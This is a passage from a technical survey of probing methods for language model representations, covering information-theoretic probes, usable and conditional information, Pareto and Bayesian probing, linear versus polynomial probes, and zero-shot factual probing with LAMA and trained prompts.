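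| Language | Part of speech, BERT | Part of speech, fastText | Estimated gain | Dependencies, BERT | Dependencies, fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 (2.2%) |
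| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 (1.2%) |
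| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 (8.0%) |

BERT beat fastText on part-of-speech labelling in only five of the eleven languages, by less than 9% each time. On dependency labelling it was ahead in all eleven, and its largest gain was about 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that multilingual BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part-of-speech labelling is a poor test because words are rarely ambiguous.

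The percentages understate BERT's advantage because they are shares of the total uncertainty, most of which the word alone removes. For English dependency labels, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what fastText leaves. FastText is also a demanding baseline because its vectors are also trained on raw text, separately for each language. A small gain over fastText is therefore weak evidence of how much either method learned from raw text.

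The negative gains look like a contradiction, since the true gain can't be below zero. They arise because each cross-entropy includes its own probe's wasted bits:

estimated gain = true gain + KL (fastText probe) − KL (BERT probe)

The estimate is negative when the BERT probe wastes more bits than the true gain and the fastText probe's waste combined. In Turkish, for example, the BERT probe must have wasted at least 0.13 bits per word more than the fastText probe. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data. Data size can't be the only factor, because the estimate is negative in Finnish, with about 163,000 training words, and positive in Marathi, with about 3,000.

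Positive estimates are just as open to error, because a poor fastText probe inflates them. The true gain can't exceed the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the word type is known. This limit is 0.14 bits when estimated from simple counts in the Korean text, but the estimated gain is 0.27 bits. Estimates from counts are usually too low, because a rare word looks unambiguous if it happens to occur with only one tag, so it's unclear which of the two figures is wrong.

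A second control function shows how large these errors can be. It gives each word type a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a one at the word's position in a list. In theory, a one-hot vector contains at least as much information as a fastText vector, because the word is enough to look up its fastText vector. But on Tamil parts of speech, the estimated remaining uncertainty was 1.57 bits with one-hot vectors and 0.47 with fastText. The one-hot probe had only 6,329 labelled examples to learn from and learned nothing about words that weren't among them. With so little data, the estimates depend heavily on how easily a probe can learn from a representation, which mutual information doesn't measure.

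### Is the dichotomy false?

Zhu and Rudzicz accept mutual information as the goal but reject the claim that there is only one explanation for a good score. They rearrange the same formula:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

H(T) is fixed, so a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information, which they interpret as a rich representation, or from a low KL divergence, which they interpret as the probe learning the task. If H(T) is 3.5 bits, a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits could mean that the representation contains 3.4 bits about T and the probe fails to use 0.3 of them, or that it contains 3.1 bits and the probe uses them all.

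Part of this disagreement is over whether "or" allows both options. Pimentel and colleagues say in a footnote that they call the dichotomy false on the assumption that Hewitt and Liang meant one or the other but not both. Zhu and Rudzicz defend a version that allows both.

Their formula also doesn't isolate the model's contribution. By the equal-information theorem, I(T;R) is the same for every representation that keeps sentences distinct. If a trained network gives a lower cross-entropy than a random one, the whole difference must be in the KL term, which Zhu and Rudzicz attribute to the probe. But the probe and its training may be identical in both cases. The KL term is lower because the trained network's vectors are easier to learn from, which is presumably what pretraining achieved.

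Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. Suppose a researcher measures both in bits, by subtracting the real cross-entropy from the control one. For a control task with labels that are independent of the representation, the result is

I(T;R) + KL (control) − KL (real) + a constant

If a control function removes all information about the label, the expression is the same but without the constant. Both methods therefore estimate the same quantity with the same kind of error, and Belinkov reports that they are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

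However, the controls that researchers used don't meet these conditions. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a vector that reveals the word also determines its random tag, so a perfect probe could encode these tags in zero bits. Li and colleagues found that control accuracy changes with the representation, which couldn't happen if the labels were independent of it. FastText vectors keep most of the information about parts of speech. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) accordingly states that the equivalence holds under idealised assumptions about randomisation.

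The experimental evidence is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings on English, French and Spanish parts of speech, using multilingual BERT. They ranked the probes by selectivity and by gain, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. But with correlations this low, the two criteria usually lead to different choices of probe. The comparison also measured selectivity in accuracy, whereas the derivation uses bits.

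The two criteria did agree on some general advice, which was to use a small penalty on large weights, train for at least 24,000 steps and, in most cases, use smaller probes. The preference for smaller probes is hard to reconcile with reading Pimentel and colleagues' argument as a case for large ones.

### The encryption objection

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reject the first premise, that probing should estimate mutual information. They compare an encrypted document with a readable copy. With a fixed key, each document has its own encrypted version, so by the theorem's reasoning both versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic. But someone without the key can learn the topic only from the readable copy. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference because it puts no limit on the computation used to extract the topic, even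 if that includes breaking the code.

Suppose we give every possible sentence its own whole number. The number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, but a probe trained on the labels for sentences 17 and 18 learns nothing about sentence 19. BERT's vectors are useful because they hold the information in a form that probes can learn to read. Pimentel and colleagues conclude from a theorem about mutual information that probing isn't meaningful, at least as they define it. Hewitt and colleagues conclude from the same theorem that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing.

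The second conclusion is more convincing. Researchers use probes to find out what a network has learned, and a quantity that is the same before and after training can't measure that. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, and Pimentel and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They acknowledged that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously, though they didn't attempt to do so. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) later traced the unintuitive result to the assumption that the true probabilities are known. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* treats the problem as a general paradox of information theory, which also seems to imply that a game-playing program learns almost nothing by practising against itself.

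Unlimited flexibility in reading a network's vectors is also a problem outside probing. Some researchers test whether a network implements a particular algorithm by changing its internal states and checking whether its output changes as the algorithm's would. This requires a map from the network's vectors to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for identifying who receives something in a sentence, although the models couldn't do the task.

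Researchers therefore have to limit the probe's complexity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues agree that choosing probes by performance alone reveals nothing about the representation, but they show that choosing by simplicity alone is misleading too. The simplest probes can use little more than a word's identity, which one-hot vectors provide in the most convenient form. With these probes, one-hot and random vectors almost always appear to encode more linguistic structure than BERT's representations on part-of-speech and dependency labelling. The paper proposes plotting the best accuracy that probes reach at each level of complexity, and comparing representations by the whole curve.

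## Information that a limited probe can use

One way to limit probes is to decide in advance which ones are allowed. We can then measure how much information those probes can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

### Usable information

Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear probes, which means every possible choice of W and b. H_V(T|R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach when it predicts the label T from the representation R. H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach with no input, which for a linear probe means adjusting only b. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

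I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Suppose the labels have an entropy of 1.5 bits, the best linear probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits, and the best multilayer probe reaches 0.1 bits. Linear probes can then use 1.3 bits of the representation's information about the labels, and multilayer probes can use 1.4 bits. If the probe family V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

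The family must meet a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. For any prediction a probe in the family can make, the family must also include a probe that makes that prediction whatever the input. Linear probes meet this condition because W can be all zeros, which leaves only b. The condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, since the best probe can always ignore an unhelpful input.

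Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is whether they match. The pair determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither number alone helps predict the label, and a linear probe can only add up their separate contributions. It can do no better than assign each answer a probability of ½, so the usable information is 0 bits. Now suppose the network's next layer computes the product ab, which is 1 if the numbers match and −1 if they don't. A linear probe can read the label from the product, so the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

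This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the computation makes existing information easier to use without creating any. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. They also point out that usable information can depend on the direction of prediction. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard, so for any realistic family the primes provide far more usable information about the product than the product provides about the primes.

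Usable information can therefore differ between a trained network and a random one, even if both keep all sentences distinct and so have the same mutual information with the labels. It is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that with N examples, the estimate is within

4ℜ + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. Here B limits how large the logarithm of any predicted probability can be, and ℜ is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, but ℜ is larger for more flexible families, so these need more data.

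The definition does not account for how many labels it takes to find the best probe. If linear probes can read every word's identity from a representation, a linear probe that has memorised a tag for each word gets full credit. Codelength, by contrast, includes the bits used in learning. Hewitt and colleagues regard the two measures as complementary. Their paper, *Conditional probing*, deals with word identity by changing how researchers use a baseline.

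### Conditioning on a baseline

Researchers usually probe a representation and a baseline separately, then subtract the baseline's score from the representation's. Pimentel and colleagues calculated their gain this way, with control functions. But subtraction can be misleading when the representation and the baseline contain different information.

Suppose there are two equally common tags. The word alone determines the tag for 90% of tokens, and the representation determines it only for the other 10%. The two tags are also equally common within each group.

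- A probe on word identity has no uncertainty about 90% of tokens and 1 bit about each of the others. The average is 0.1 bits, so it has used 0.9 bits.
- A probe on the representation has 0.9 bits of uncertainty left, so it has used 0.1 bits.
- Subtracting gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits, which suggests that the representation is much worse than the baseline.
- A probe that receives both has no uncertainty left. Compared with the probe on word identity alone, it has gained 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 bits.

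The last figure is what the representation adds to the word. Hewitt and colleagues call it conditional usable information:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

where B is the baseline. To estimate it, they train one probe on the baseline vector joined end to end with the representation, and another on the baseline vector joined with zeros. They then subtract the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's.

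A linear probe is enough in this example if the information has a suitable form. Suppose the baseline is 1 or −1 for words that determine the tag and 0 for other words, while the representation is 0 for words that determine the tag and 1 or −1 for the others. Their sum is then always 1 or −1, which gives the tag.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo, with its context-free word vectors as the baseline. The table gives their results in bits.

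| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (finer English tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang suggested that layer 1 might only look better for parts of speech because words are easier to identify there. The new results partly support this. Layer 1's lead falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02 on the 17 tags and from 0.04 to 0.01 on the finer tags. The smallest of these differences may be noise. Adding the baseline can't make the best probe in the family worse, so the conditional figure should never be lower than the one from subtraction. For sentiment on layer 1 it is 0.01 bits lower, so errors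 in the estimates must be at least about that large.

The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and a revised training procedure. The version tested has 12 layers above its context-free vectors. Measured by subtraction, the information about the 17 part-of-speech tags peaks at 0.219 bits in layer 4 and falls by a fifth, to 0.175, in layer 12. The conditional measure peaks at 0.227 bits in layer 8 and is still 0.219 in layer 12. The later layers therefore lose mainly what the word itself reveals about its tag and keep nearly all of what context adds. Earlier studies that found part-of-speech information declining in later layers were partly measuring the loss of word identity.

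The correction matters less for the other properties. For dependency labels, the drop from the best layer to the last is 14% with subtraction and 10% with conditioning. For entities and sentiment, the pattern across layers hardly changes.

Conditioning on context-free vectors separates the contribution of context from that of word identity. An untrained layer also mixes in neighbouring words, so it could have positive conditional information too. Researchers therefore still need to compare the model with an untrained copy to separate the effects of pretraining from those of architecture.

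### Accuracy against complexity

Usable information depends on a single family of probes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues instead train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate.

The hypervolume summarises the frontier in one number, the area under it. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and the frontier has two probes, one with complexity 0.2 and 80% accuracy and the other with complexity 0.6 and 90% accuracy. The best available accuracy is 80% between 0.2 and 0.6 and 90% from 0.6 to 1, so the hypervolume is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.68. Pimentel and colleagues recommend publishing the curve as well, because the hypervolume does not show the complexity at which one representation overtakes another.

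They measured complexity in three ways. For linear probes, one measure is the rank of W, the number of independent values that the probe extracts from a vector before it computes the scores. Another is the nuclear norm, the sum of W's singular values, which roughly measures the overall size of its weights. The third, which also works for multilayer probes, is the accuracy that a probe reaches on its training examples when the researchers shuffle the labels before training it. Unlike in a control task, two tokens of the same word can get different labels, so the probe has to memorise individual examples rather than word types.

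The rank measure shows why one-hot vectors do best with the simplest probes. A rank-1 probe reduces every vector to a single number. With one-hot vectors, W has a separate column for each word type, so training can choose the most useful number for each word independently. With BERT's vectors, training has to find one direction that works for all words. The experiments may have exaggerated this advantage, because training in the one-hot condition also adjusted the word vectors, while the paper's nuclear-norm penalty covers only W. Some of what the probe learned may therefore not have counted as complexity.

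With complexity measured by the nuclear norm, the English part-of-speech frontier consisted of one-hot vectors at the simple end and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, at the complex end. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors together beat multilingual BERT at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues attributed these results to the tasks, which leave little room for a contextual model to do better. A lookup rule that mostly gives each word its most common training label was 72 to 87% accurate on parts of speech in the five languages they studied, and a similar rule for pairs of words was 58 to 68% accurate on dependency labels.

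They therefore moved to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word each word depends on, rather than label a link it has been given. The probe passes each word's vector through two small networks, one for the word's role as head and one for its role as dependent. It then scores each possible pair as Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe does. Accuracy is the share of words for which the probe finds the right head. The next table gives hypervolumes for all three tasks, using the shuffled-label measure of complexity.

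| Language | Part of speech, BERT | Part of speech, fastText | Dependency labels, BERT | Dependency labels, fastText | Parsing, BERT | Parsing, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
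| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

BERT's lead in English grows from 0.04 on parts of speech to 0.11 on dependency labels and 0.17 on parsing. The gap is also much wider on parsing in Basque and Finnish, but in Turkish it is only 0.04, and in Marathi fastText stays ahead. The Marathi dataset is tiny, so BERT's probes may not have had enough examples. In English, random vectors reached 0.39 on parsing, almost the same as fastText, and one-hot vectors reached 0.32.

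Even in parsing, one-hot vectors gave the best results when probes were very constrained, as measured by the nuclear norm. BERT's advantage appears only once the probe is complex enough to use context.

### A learner with a prior and limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell define ease of extraction by how much the probe knows about the task, rather than by how simple the probe is. They treat it as a Bayesian learner, which starts with prior beliefs about its own weights and updates them as it sees labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the number of bits that the representation saves this learner at a given point in its training:

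I_θ(R → T | data) = H_θ(T | data) − H_θ(T | R, data)

Each term is a cross-entropy. It uses the true frequencies of the labels but the learner's current predictions.

Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose X and Y are the results of two independent fair coin flips, but a learner that has seen no data believes that they tend to match. Without Y, it gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each, and its cross-entropy for X is 1 bit. After seeing Y, it gives a probability of ⅔ to X matching Y and ⅓ to X differing. The flips match half the time, so its cross-entropy is now ½ × 0.585 + ½ × 1.585 = 1.085 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore 1 − 1.085 = −0.085 bits, although the ordinary mutual information is zero.

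The data-processing inequality doesn't hold here either, so converting sentences into BERT's vectors can increase the information that a learner with limited data extracts from them. This advantage may disappear as the learner gets more data. If the learner's possible beliefs include the true distribution, then under certain technical conditions its Bayesian mutual information approaches the ordinary mutual information, which is the same for every representation that keeps sentences distinct. If those beliefs don't include the true distribution, the Bayesian mutual information approaches the usable information for the learner's family of probes.

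The important measure is therefore how quickly the information rises. Pimentel and Cotterell plotted the information against the number of labelled examples in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They used 50 dataset sizes for each task, from a single example to the whole collection, and probes with up to two hidden layers. On parts of speech, random vectors started far behind fastText but slowly approached it, most visibly in English. In English, ALBERT made information available fastest, while multilingual BERT did about as well as fastText in the other three languages.

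On English dependency labels, BERT and related models gave negative information with very few examples, while fastText gave positive information. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that the high-dimensional vectors let the probe overfit. They also use their curves to answer the earlier call for harder tasks, arguing that even part-of-speech tagging is hard with few labels and so can still distinguish representations.

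These experiments were only approximately Bayesian. A full Bayesian learner averages its predictions over all plausible weights, which takes too much computation for a multilayer probe, so Pimentel and Cotterell used only the most probable weights. Each point on their curves therefore comes from an ordinary probe with a penalty on large weights. The overfitting may be partly due to this shortcut, since averaging usually makes predictions less confident when data is scarce.

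The curves are closely related to online codelength, but they level off as the dataset grows, while codelength keeps increasing. Pimentel and Cotterell show that surplus description length can also grow without limit if the target loss is the true entropy and the weights are continuous, because the learner never finishes refining the weights. Whitney and colleagues' definition allows a higher target, which prevents this unlimited growth if the probe's loss can reach the target and stay below it.

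### Choosing the family, the complexity measure or the prior

All these methods require a choice that the data can't settle, and the choice can change the answer. In the example with two matching numbers, the usable information is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for probes that can multiply.

In Pareto probing, the choice of complexity measure can change which representation ranks higher. On Finnish parts of speech, fastText has a larger hypervolume than BERT under the nuclear norm (0.90 against 0.86), but a smaller one under rank (0.78 against 0.80), and the two are equal under the shuffled-label measure. The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues had to set one to calculate the hypervolume. They chose 400 for the two labelling tasks, and a different limit would have given more or less weight to the simplest probes.

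To measure Bayesian mutual information, researchers must choose a prior. Pimentel and Cotterell gave each weight in their multilayer probes a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 10. A narrower prior would have kept the weights closer to zero and might have prevented some of the negative results on dependency labels.

Sutter and colleagues found the same difficulty when matching neural networks to algorithms, and called it the non-linear representation dilemma. Once researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

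Hewitt and colleagues suggest treating the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the model stores a property. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, for example, tests one geometry for syntax trees. Other researchers have since proposed different geometries, such as hyperbolic space. If one of these probes fails, that is evidence against the geometry it tests, but not against the presence of syntax in the vectors.

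This approach is persuasive because it makes the result of a probing experiment specific enough to be falsified. But it works only if researchers have a reason for their hypothesis other than the probing score. Trying one family of probes after another until one succeeds would bring back the original problem, since a flexible enough family can succeed on almost any representation. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise choosing the family for reasons outside the theory of usable information.

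*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* recommends similar precision for the popular claim that language models store properties linearly, with the model, layer, property, dataset and a tolerance ε all stated. The property is linearly represented if some weights W and bias b keep the average loss within ε. Broader versions of the claim are less useful. Counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, have already undermined the claim that all properties are stored as linear directions. The weaker claim that only some properties are stored this way is almost impossible to refute.

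A linear softmax probe could identify all seven days of the week when they lie on a circle, because each point on a circle lies further out in its own direction than any of the others. The probe's accuracy alone would not reveal that the days form a circle rather than some other arrangement.

The definition of the property matters as much as the probe. In one study that the survey describes, researchers probed an existing GPT model, trained on records of Othello games, for the colour of each piece. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, linear probes reached 99%. Colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, just as the earlier label depended on whether two numbers matched. A non-linear probe could combine the two to predict colour, but its success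 would wrongly suggest that the model stores colour itself.

### Linear and non-linear probes

The usual argument for linear probes is that they can do little computation of their own, although Hewitt and Liang found that they can still memorise many words. Another argument is that a language model computes its scores for the next word by applying a linear map to its final vector, so training should encourage it to arrange information linearly in that vector.

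This second argument applies directly only to the last layer. Critics cited by Pimentel and colleagues object that training doesn't explicitly optimize for linear separability of linguistic properties, so there is little reason to expect it. According to the survey, theoretical results support linear structure in the final layer, but experiments usually find it most clearly in the middle layers, and no one has fully explained this.

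Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried to derive the right family of probes from a principle instead of choosing it. Their argument has four steps.

1. Suppose two models give identical scores to every possible next word. Under standard assumptions, an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift, converts one model's final vectors into the other's, and this map is reversible.
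2. Behaviour alone can't show which of the two sets of coordinates is the right one. A suitable family of probes should therefore be able to make the same predictions in either. Linear probes can, because adjusting W and b cancels out the change. Probes that may use only a few of the vector's individual numbers can't.
3. The family should also be simple. Lee and Kondor interpret this to mean that all its scoring functions are weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions.
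4. They prove that the only families of continuous scoring functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some maximum degree (apart from the trivial family that always gives zero).

Linear probes are polynomials of degree 1. Degree-2 probes can also use products of two numbers, which is enough to detect whether a and b match. In a synthetic test of this kind, linear probes were 50.1% accurate and degree-2 probes were 100% accurate.

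The proof narrows the choice of probe but doesn't determine which degree to use. It excludes ordinary multilayer probes only because of how Lee and Kondor define simplicity. Multilayer probes of a fixed size can adapt to an affine change of coordinates just as linear ones can, but the sum of two may need a larger network. The symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the middle layers may have different symmetries that would allow richer families of probes.

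Their test on subject–verb agreement shows what a more powerful probe can add. They trained linear probes on individual words in three Pythia models, which gave 30 scores for a subject and 30 for a verb. A second probe used these 60 scores to predict whether the subject and verb agreed in number. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

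| Model size (parameters) | Linear | Degree 2, all products | Degree 2, one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The "one product" probe, which multiplies two weighted sums of the scores, beat the linear probe by 17 to 20 points. It also beat the probe that could use all products, which overfitted its training data. However, Lee and Kondor took each subject and verb from different sentences so that the probe couldn't use other similarities between words in the same sentence. The models had therefore never processed the two words together and couldn't have computed whether they agreed. The models represented each word's grammatical number, and the probe compared them. The result is good evidence that a degree-2 probe can combine two linear signals, but not that the models represent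 agreement.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a significant performance gap between linear and non-linear probes as a sign that the model stores the information non-linearly. But the non-linear probe may instead be combining simpler properties that the model stores, and this explanation fits the Othello example better.

In some recent experiments, the choice between linear and non-linear probes made little difference to the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes were more accurate overall but led to the same findings. With both kinds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher than LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy rose through layer 20 and then declined. The paper's main experiments used linear probes.

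*PoolBench* (2026) compared linear and multilayer probes on individual concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Both kinds were nearly perfect on easy concepts, such as those about a text's register, and close to chance on hard ones. On some hard syntactic concepts, the linear probe scored lower than the multilayer one by more than the benchmark's tolerance of 0.02 AUROC in at least one model. But the multilayer probe was also near chance on these concepts, so its extra flexibility revealed little that the linear probe had missed.

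## Testing a model with few labels or none

Even a limited probe learns something from its labels. To avoid this, researchers can replace the probe with the pretrained model's own output layer, which already turns the model's vectors into word predictions. They call this zero-shot testing because the model gets no training examples for the task.

### Missing words and minimal pairs

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used this approach to test factual knowledge. In their benchmark, LAMA, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. They wrote one template by hand for each relation, filled in the subject and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". The model then ranked about 21,000 words for the blank, and its answer counted as correct if it ranked the right word first.

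On 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, BERT-large averaged 32.3%, compared with 22.0% for always giving the most common answer for each relation. It scored 74.5% on capitals, and it ranked the right word among its top ten for about 60% of all facts.

Researchers can test a model's grammar with minimal pairs. Each pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and the same sentence with "are". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinets" it gives "is" a probability of 0.12 and "are" 0.04, and that the remaining words are equally likely in both sentences. The grammatical sentence is then three times as probable. "Cabinets" makes this pair harder, because a model that relied on the nearest noun would prefer "are".

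The sentences must be paired because probability also depends on length, word frequency and meaning. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well in such pairs but poorly across unrelated sentences.

Neither test trains a probe, so a correct answer can't come from that training. It can still come from a shortcut the model learned in pretraining, such as guessing that people with Italian-sounding names were born in Rome. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report results on a version of LAMA that leaves out facts a name gives away. With BERT-base, the hand-written templates scored 31.1% on the full benchmark but 21.8% on this version, less than the 23.8% from always giving the most common answer.

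Irrelevant words can also change a model's answer. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) put a wrong answer before questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy dropped sharply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements.

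### Why a wrong answer is weak evidence

A model can also fail because of the prompt's wording. LAMA tests whether a model knows which continent a place is on with the template "___ is located in ___". For Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, BERT-base predicted "Wales", which is true, but the expected answer was "Europe".

For citizenship, the hand-written template was the ungrammatical "___ is ___ citizen", and BERT-base got none of the 966 facts right. With "___ is a citizen of ___", it got 41.5% right. Adding just one word to the template for a person's position, from "has the position of ___" to "has the position of a ___", raised the share of people for whom BERT answered "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%. "Bishop" was the correct answer for 27.3% of them.

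Petroni and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) supports this interpretation. It tested each fact with many prompts and found that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates two properties that LAMA combines. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context, such as the source text up to the missing word, and as known only if the model can recall it however the question is phrased, including in reverse.

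Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that this can underestimate a model's linguistic ability, and many small models can't reliably answer questions.

### Trained prompts

Hand-written templates may underestimate a model, so researchers have searched for better ones. AutoPrompt uses about 1,000 example facts per relation to find a string of words that makes the right answers more probable. OptiPrompt, by Zhong and colleagues, places a few vectors that need not match real words between the subject and the blank. Training adjusts these vectors while the model stays frozen. With five vectors of 768 numbers each, a prompt for BERT-base has 3,840 numbers to fit. OptiPrompt's best version raised the LAMA score from 31.1% to 48.6%.

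Zhong and colleagues showed that the training facts help predict the test facts, even though the two sets don't overlap. Researchers had assumed otherwise, since learning where Dante was born doesn't help you predict where John Donne was born. But among the continent facts, 72% have the answer "Antarctica", and subjects with "football" in their names are usually members of FIFA. A simple word-counting classifier that learned only from the training facts got 24.6% of LAMA right.

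To test whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues also trained them on a copy of BERT with random weights, which contains no facts. OptiPrompt still scored 19.9%, compared with 50.8% on the pretrained model (both on a slightly reduced test set). Most of the random copy's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation. Subtracting the two scores leaves 30.9 points, almost the same as the hand-written templates' 30.6% on that test set. But this difference is a fair estimate of what the model learned in pretraining only if the pretrained model knew none of the facts that the random copy got right, which is unlikely.

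They therefore divided LAMA into two groups. A fact is "easy" if the word-counting classifier could predict it, or if either of two partly or wholly randomised copies of BERT could do so after fine-tuning on the training facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Mined from text or paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
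| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the hand-written templates on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement could have come from the training facts. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that it helps a model recall what it learned in pretraining. For instance, it correctly gave Oslo as the place where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked, while AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen. But both trained prompts put Snowdon in Antarctica. Zhong and colleagues caution that another method might predict some of the "hard" facts from the training data.

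Testing on the random copy can miss some of what a prompt learns from the training data. AutoPrompt scored 0% on that copy, which suggests that it learned nothing by itself. But on the pretrained model, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of them, a meaningless string containing "voting municipal" and "consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person. AutoPrompt evidently needed a working language model to use the training data this way.

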